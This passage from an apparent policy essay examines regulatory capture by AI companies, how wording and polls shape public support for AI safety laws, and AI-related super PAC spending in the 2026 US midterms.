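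Yew and Judge's main example of the second is model testing. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous, and they describe the tests as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, developers say that the science of testing is too young. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two claims together favour voluntary commitments, because they imply that the tests are good enough for a company's promise but not for a law.

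The two claims are easier to reconcile than they may seem, because even a good test can become outdated once it is in a statute. Yew and Judge don't say that the tests fail to protect people, and they don't show that the argument changed legislators' votes. But SB 53 turned out much as their theory would predict, because it requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

Companies have also sought exemptions for open models. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act and got a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout SB 1047. These requests complicate Sacks's account, in which open models belong to the small competitors. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, would have benefited from a rule that spared developers who published their weights.

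### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics, from lobbying and private meetings to sponsoring research, to find out which are most common. They found 249 instances. The most frequent excuse for such tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape came next, appearing in 15.

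The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from their own collection of articles about capture and 75 from Reuters coverage around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The counts also depend on the readers' judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no tactics in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

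The study also defines capture too broadly. It counts ignoring existing law, such as copyright, but a company that breaks a law hasn't influenced the regulator by doing so. None of the 27 tactics it lists involves asking for a strict law that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the study can't show whether the kind of capture Sacks describes is rare.

Lobbying by trade associations is easy to miss in such counts. In the federal consultations that Tran and colleagues examined, trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. The researchers suggest that companies make general points while their associations make the legal case. This also lets a company appear more supportive of regulation than its association does. Google and Meta, for example, could leave it to their association NetChoice to ask for a veto of the RAISE Act. Wei and colleagues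 report that many companies support regulation in public but support it much less in private.

A company's comment may not have changed a rule, even if officials mention it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials often cite comments they reject so that the rule will survive a challenge in court.

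Groups other than AI companies might also shape the rules to their advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies, and that a central regulator would face pressure from them. A bar association, for example, might present a ban on chatbots drafting wills as a safety measure. The state laws on frontier models give such groups little opportunity to do this because they deal only with catastrophes, but a general AI agency would give them more.

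### What a company's motive can show

A company can profit from a good law. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering, so it would have been a mistake to oppose them because DuPont stood to gain.

Regulation can even benefit every company it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it for particular uses. If the state sets suitable safety standards for both kinds of company, each can invest in safety knowing that the other will too, and both can end up better off than with no rules. The result comes from a simplified model rather than data on real companies, but it shows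 why a developer's support for a law doesn't prove that someone else is losing.

Motive matters more when people have to take a company's word for something. If Anthropic says that a rule would be cheap for start-ups, legislators should ask the start-ups. A company's admission that hurts its own interests, such as one about a serious flaw in its best-selling model, deserves more trust than a warning about a rival's model. The same caution applies to critics such as Sacks, who is a venture capitalist, because venture capitalists tend to do well when start-ups face few rules.

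A person's record can also help show their motives. In January 2020, before Anthropic existed, Clark was working at OpenAI, which had hardly any products to protect. That month, he and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy oversight from them. Clark is therefore unlikely to have invented his fears to help Anthropic, though this doesn't explain why the company's investors tolerate them.

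How companies respond to California's new bills, AB 1 and SB 27, could reveal more about their motives, because the bills would cost the leading developers much more than SB 53 does. A company that backed SB 53 only because it was cheap should oppose both. One that wants to hold back start-ups should support AB 1, which covers some of them, but not SB 27, whose limits don't apply to them. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe should support both bills or propose something equally strict. Supporting SB 27 wouldn't quite prove good faith, since the leading company might welcome a limit that stopped the other four from catching up.

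## How wording and campaigns affect support for AI laws

Most voters will never read SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so their opinions of these laws depend largely on how other people describe them. *Framing* means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others.

A speaker can frame an issue by putting the same facts in different words. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When students read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When other students read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

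Speakers can also emphasise different facts. A supporter of SB 27 might talk about an AI that escapes its developer's control, and an opponent about a cancer drug that arrives a year late because the state capped research. Both can be honest, but their audiences will have different consequences in mind when they decide whether to support the bill.

A developer in New York owes the same amount whether the state's levy is called a "fee" or a "tax," but "tax" suggests that the state can spend the money on anything, which isn't true of this levy.

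Polls and experiments can show which description of a law persuades people, but not which one is true. The levy's legal limits would stay the same even if 80% of New Yorkers came to believe it was a tax, and a frightening advert that doubled support for the Illinois audit would not improve the auditors' work.

### What the polls asked

The Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, jointly ran the most recent of four American polls on AI policy from 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds some detail. Fox News paid for the poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran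 its own poll for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* comes from Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups.

| Poll | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
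| AP-NORC | The same | Importance of keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| AP-NORC | The same | Importance of promoting innovation | About 50% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Fox News | Registered voters, published 28 May | Urgency of federal action on AI regulation | "Extremely" 40%, "very" 37% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Federal oversight of advanced AI, asked in eight ways | 59% to 78% in favour |
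| AI Policy Institute | The same | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% agreed |
| Change Research | 1,741 registered voters, 5–18 February | Rules, or keeping America's lead in AI | More chose rules |

The think tank's poll is the clearest example of how much support depends on the question. In the same two-day survey, 59% of voters supported testing the most capable models for national-security risks, and 86% supported an off switch. A critic calling support for regulation lukewarm and a campaigner calling it overwhelming could both quote this poll accurately.

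Part of that 27-point gap reflects the difference between a test and an off switch. Part of it probably reflects the question format. The off-switch question asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. Most of the eight oversight questions asked them to choose between two positions instead. Even so, the AI Policy Institute found that support for oversight exceeded opposition by at least five to two on every question. At 59% support, that ratio means no more than 24% were against and at least 17% had no opinion. Those undecided people are presumably the easiest to sway with a well-chosen phrase.

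A question can also change the result by stating a tradeoff. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, so they could call both human control and innovation very important. In the Fox News poll, voters had to rank the two, and most put protecting the public interest first. Change Research told voters that rules might make America lose its lead over China, a warning that President Trump and David Sacks also give, but voters still preferred rules.

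That is a tougher question, but the people answering it would not notice the loss of a national lead that week. A pollster who asked them to accept a later cancer treatment or a higher phone bill might get a different answer. General worry about AI also doesn't establish support for a particular law. The finding that 64% think AI is developing too fast doesn't show whether they consider 15 days the right deadline for an incident report.

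Party loyalty doesn't yet determine most people's views on AI laws. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In the same poll, 23% of respondents said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Wording may matter more while the issue isn't strongly partisan, because voters can't just follow their party.

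### Experiments on aims and labels

Polls differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of a phrase. An experiment can isolate it by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same text.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came fairly close to testing the dispute over safety laws. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person read a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks, then compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. The proposals varied at random in three respects:

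- whether the aim was people's safety or technological innovation;
- whether governments or private companies would write the rules;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety rather than innovation. If both aims appeared equally often, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This gap was roughly four times as large as the one between government and private rules, or between international and national ones. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was small enough to be due to chance.

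Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents in their support for government rules, although they had expected the left to favour them more strongly. People's views of how risky and unpredictable AI was mattered more. This suggests a campaign could shift opinion more by changing how dangerous AI seems than by appealing to people's views on the size of the state. People with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs leaned less towards safety than everyone else, which may matter because legislators and their advisers tend to come from that group.

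The experiment is limited as evidence about SB 53 because its proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, not with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing safety. Rules aimed at innovation and rules aimed at safety are different rules, so the 12 points reflect what people want from regulation more than how they react to two descriptions of one law. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so not many respondents were choosing between regulation and no regulation.

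Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test the words "tax" or "meddling" either. The nearest good evidence on "tax" comes from environmental policy, and it applies to AI only by analogy. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), the psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber had 898 Americans choose between products that were identical except that one cost more, to pay for the carbon dioxide it caused. Some people read that the extra charge was a carbon "tax" and others that it was a carbon "offset". Republicans and independents were less willing to pay the charge when it was called a tax, but the label made no difference to Democrats.

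If the same holds for AI laws, calling New York's levy a tax would turn some conservatives against it and change few liberals' minds. But the people in that experiment were choosing whether to pay the charge themselves, whereas large AI developers pay New York's levy. Many voters might like the levy better if they thought it was a tax on big technology companies, so critics who call it a tax could increase support for it.

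Campaigners also test whole scripts. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) compares reactions to a speech for safety measures with reactions to a "techno-optimistic" one. Respondents didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapid improvements in health. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that America would restrain itself while China did not, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. An argument that AI is dehumanising did well with both liberals and conservatives. But Engagious itself describes the optimistic script as full of weak arguments, so we can't infer much from its poor results about how a skilled opponent would do.

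### The campaign groups of 2026

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through the November 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. AI groups spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

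Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

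Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, set out to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may limit less than it seems to, since a group whose policy research and advertising are funded can raise other money for campaigns. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

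They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including more than $20 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
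| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected his law, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't ask voters to judge the law either. One of its adverts attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities. That attack was likely to lose him Democratic votes, but it had nothing to do with incident reports. The network may have cared less about changing minds on AI than about showing other legislators that backing a safety law could put their seats at risk. Sledge describes the same method in the cryptocurrency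 industry, whose super PAC punished unfriendly candidates in 2024.

In the general election, the AI industry's opponents talked about AI more openly than its supporters did. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", after the buildings that house the computers that run AI. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats ran adverts against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

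Both camps' claims about their election results need some care. A group can win nearly every race by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidates lost in New York and Florida. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Party probably explains those defeats better than the candidates' views on AI.

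### Whether AI decided votes

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have helped them. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. People complained about electricity bills, water use and environmental harm, and some in focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A law like SB 53 addresses none of these complaints, so the ballot results are weak evidence of support for frontier safety laws.

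AI hardly seems to have mattered when people chose between candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues in its post-election poll, at "one percent of what drove their vote". Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) has a far higher figure in its title. Both figures could be right if Cygnal's counts only people's main reason and EPIC's counts any reason, since a voter can care most about prices and still dislike a candidate's ties to the AI industry.

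Cygnal's figure fits Hashim's (2026) judgment in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The South Carolina margin also supports this judgment. If AI had made 1% of voters there switch from Graham to Andrews, the margin would have moved by two points, less than Andrews's 4.4-point win. But people are not very good at explaining their own votes, and "Data Center Darline" may have swayed some who would have told a pollster they were voting about the cost of living.

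An issue can also shape laws without deciding elections. Hashim argues that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money, and he expects them to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He also writes that safety groups "won big", which seems to conflict with their losses in New York and Florida, though he may mean other races. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto.
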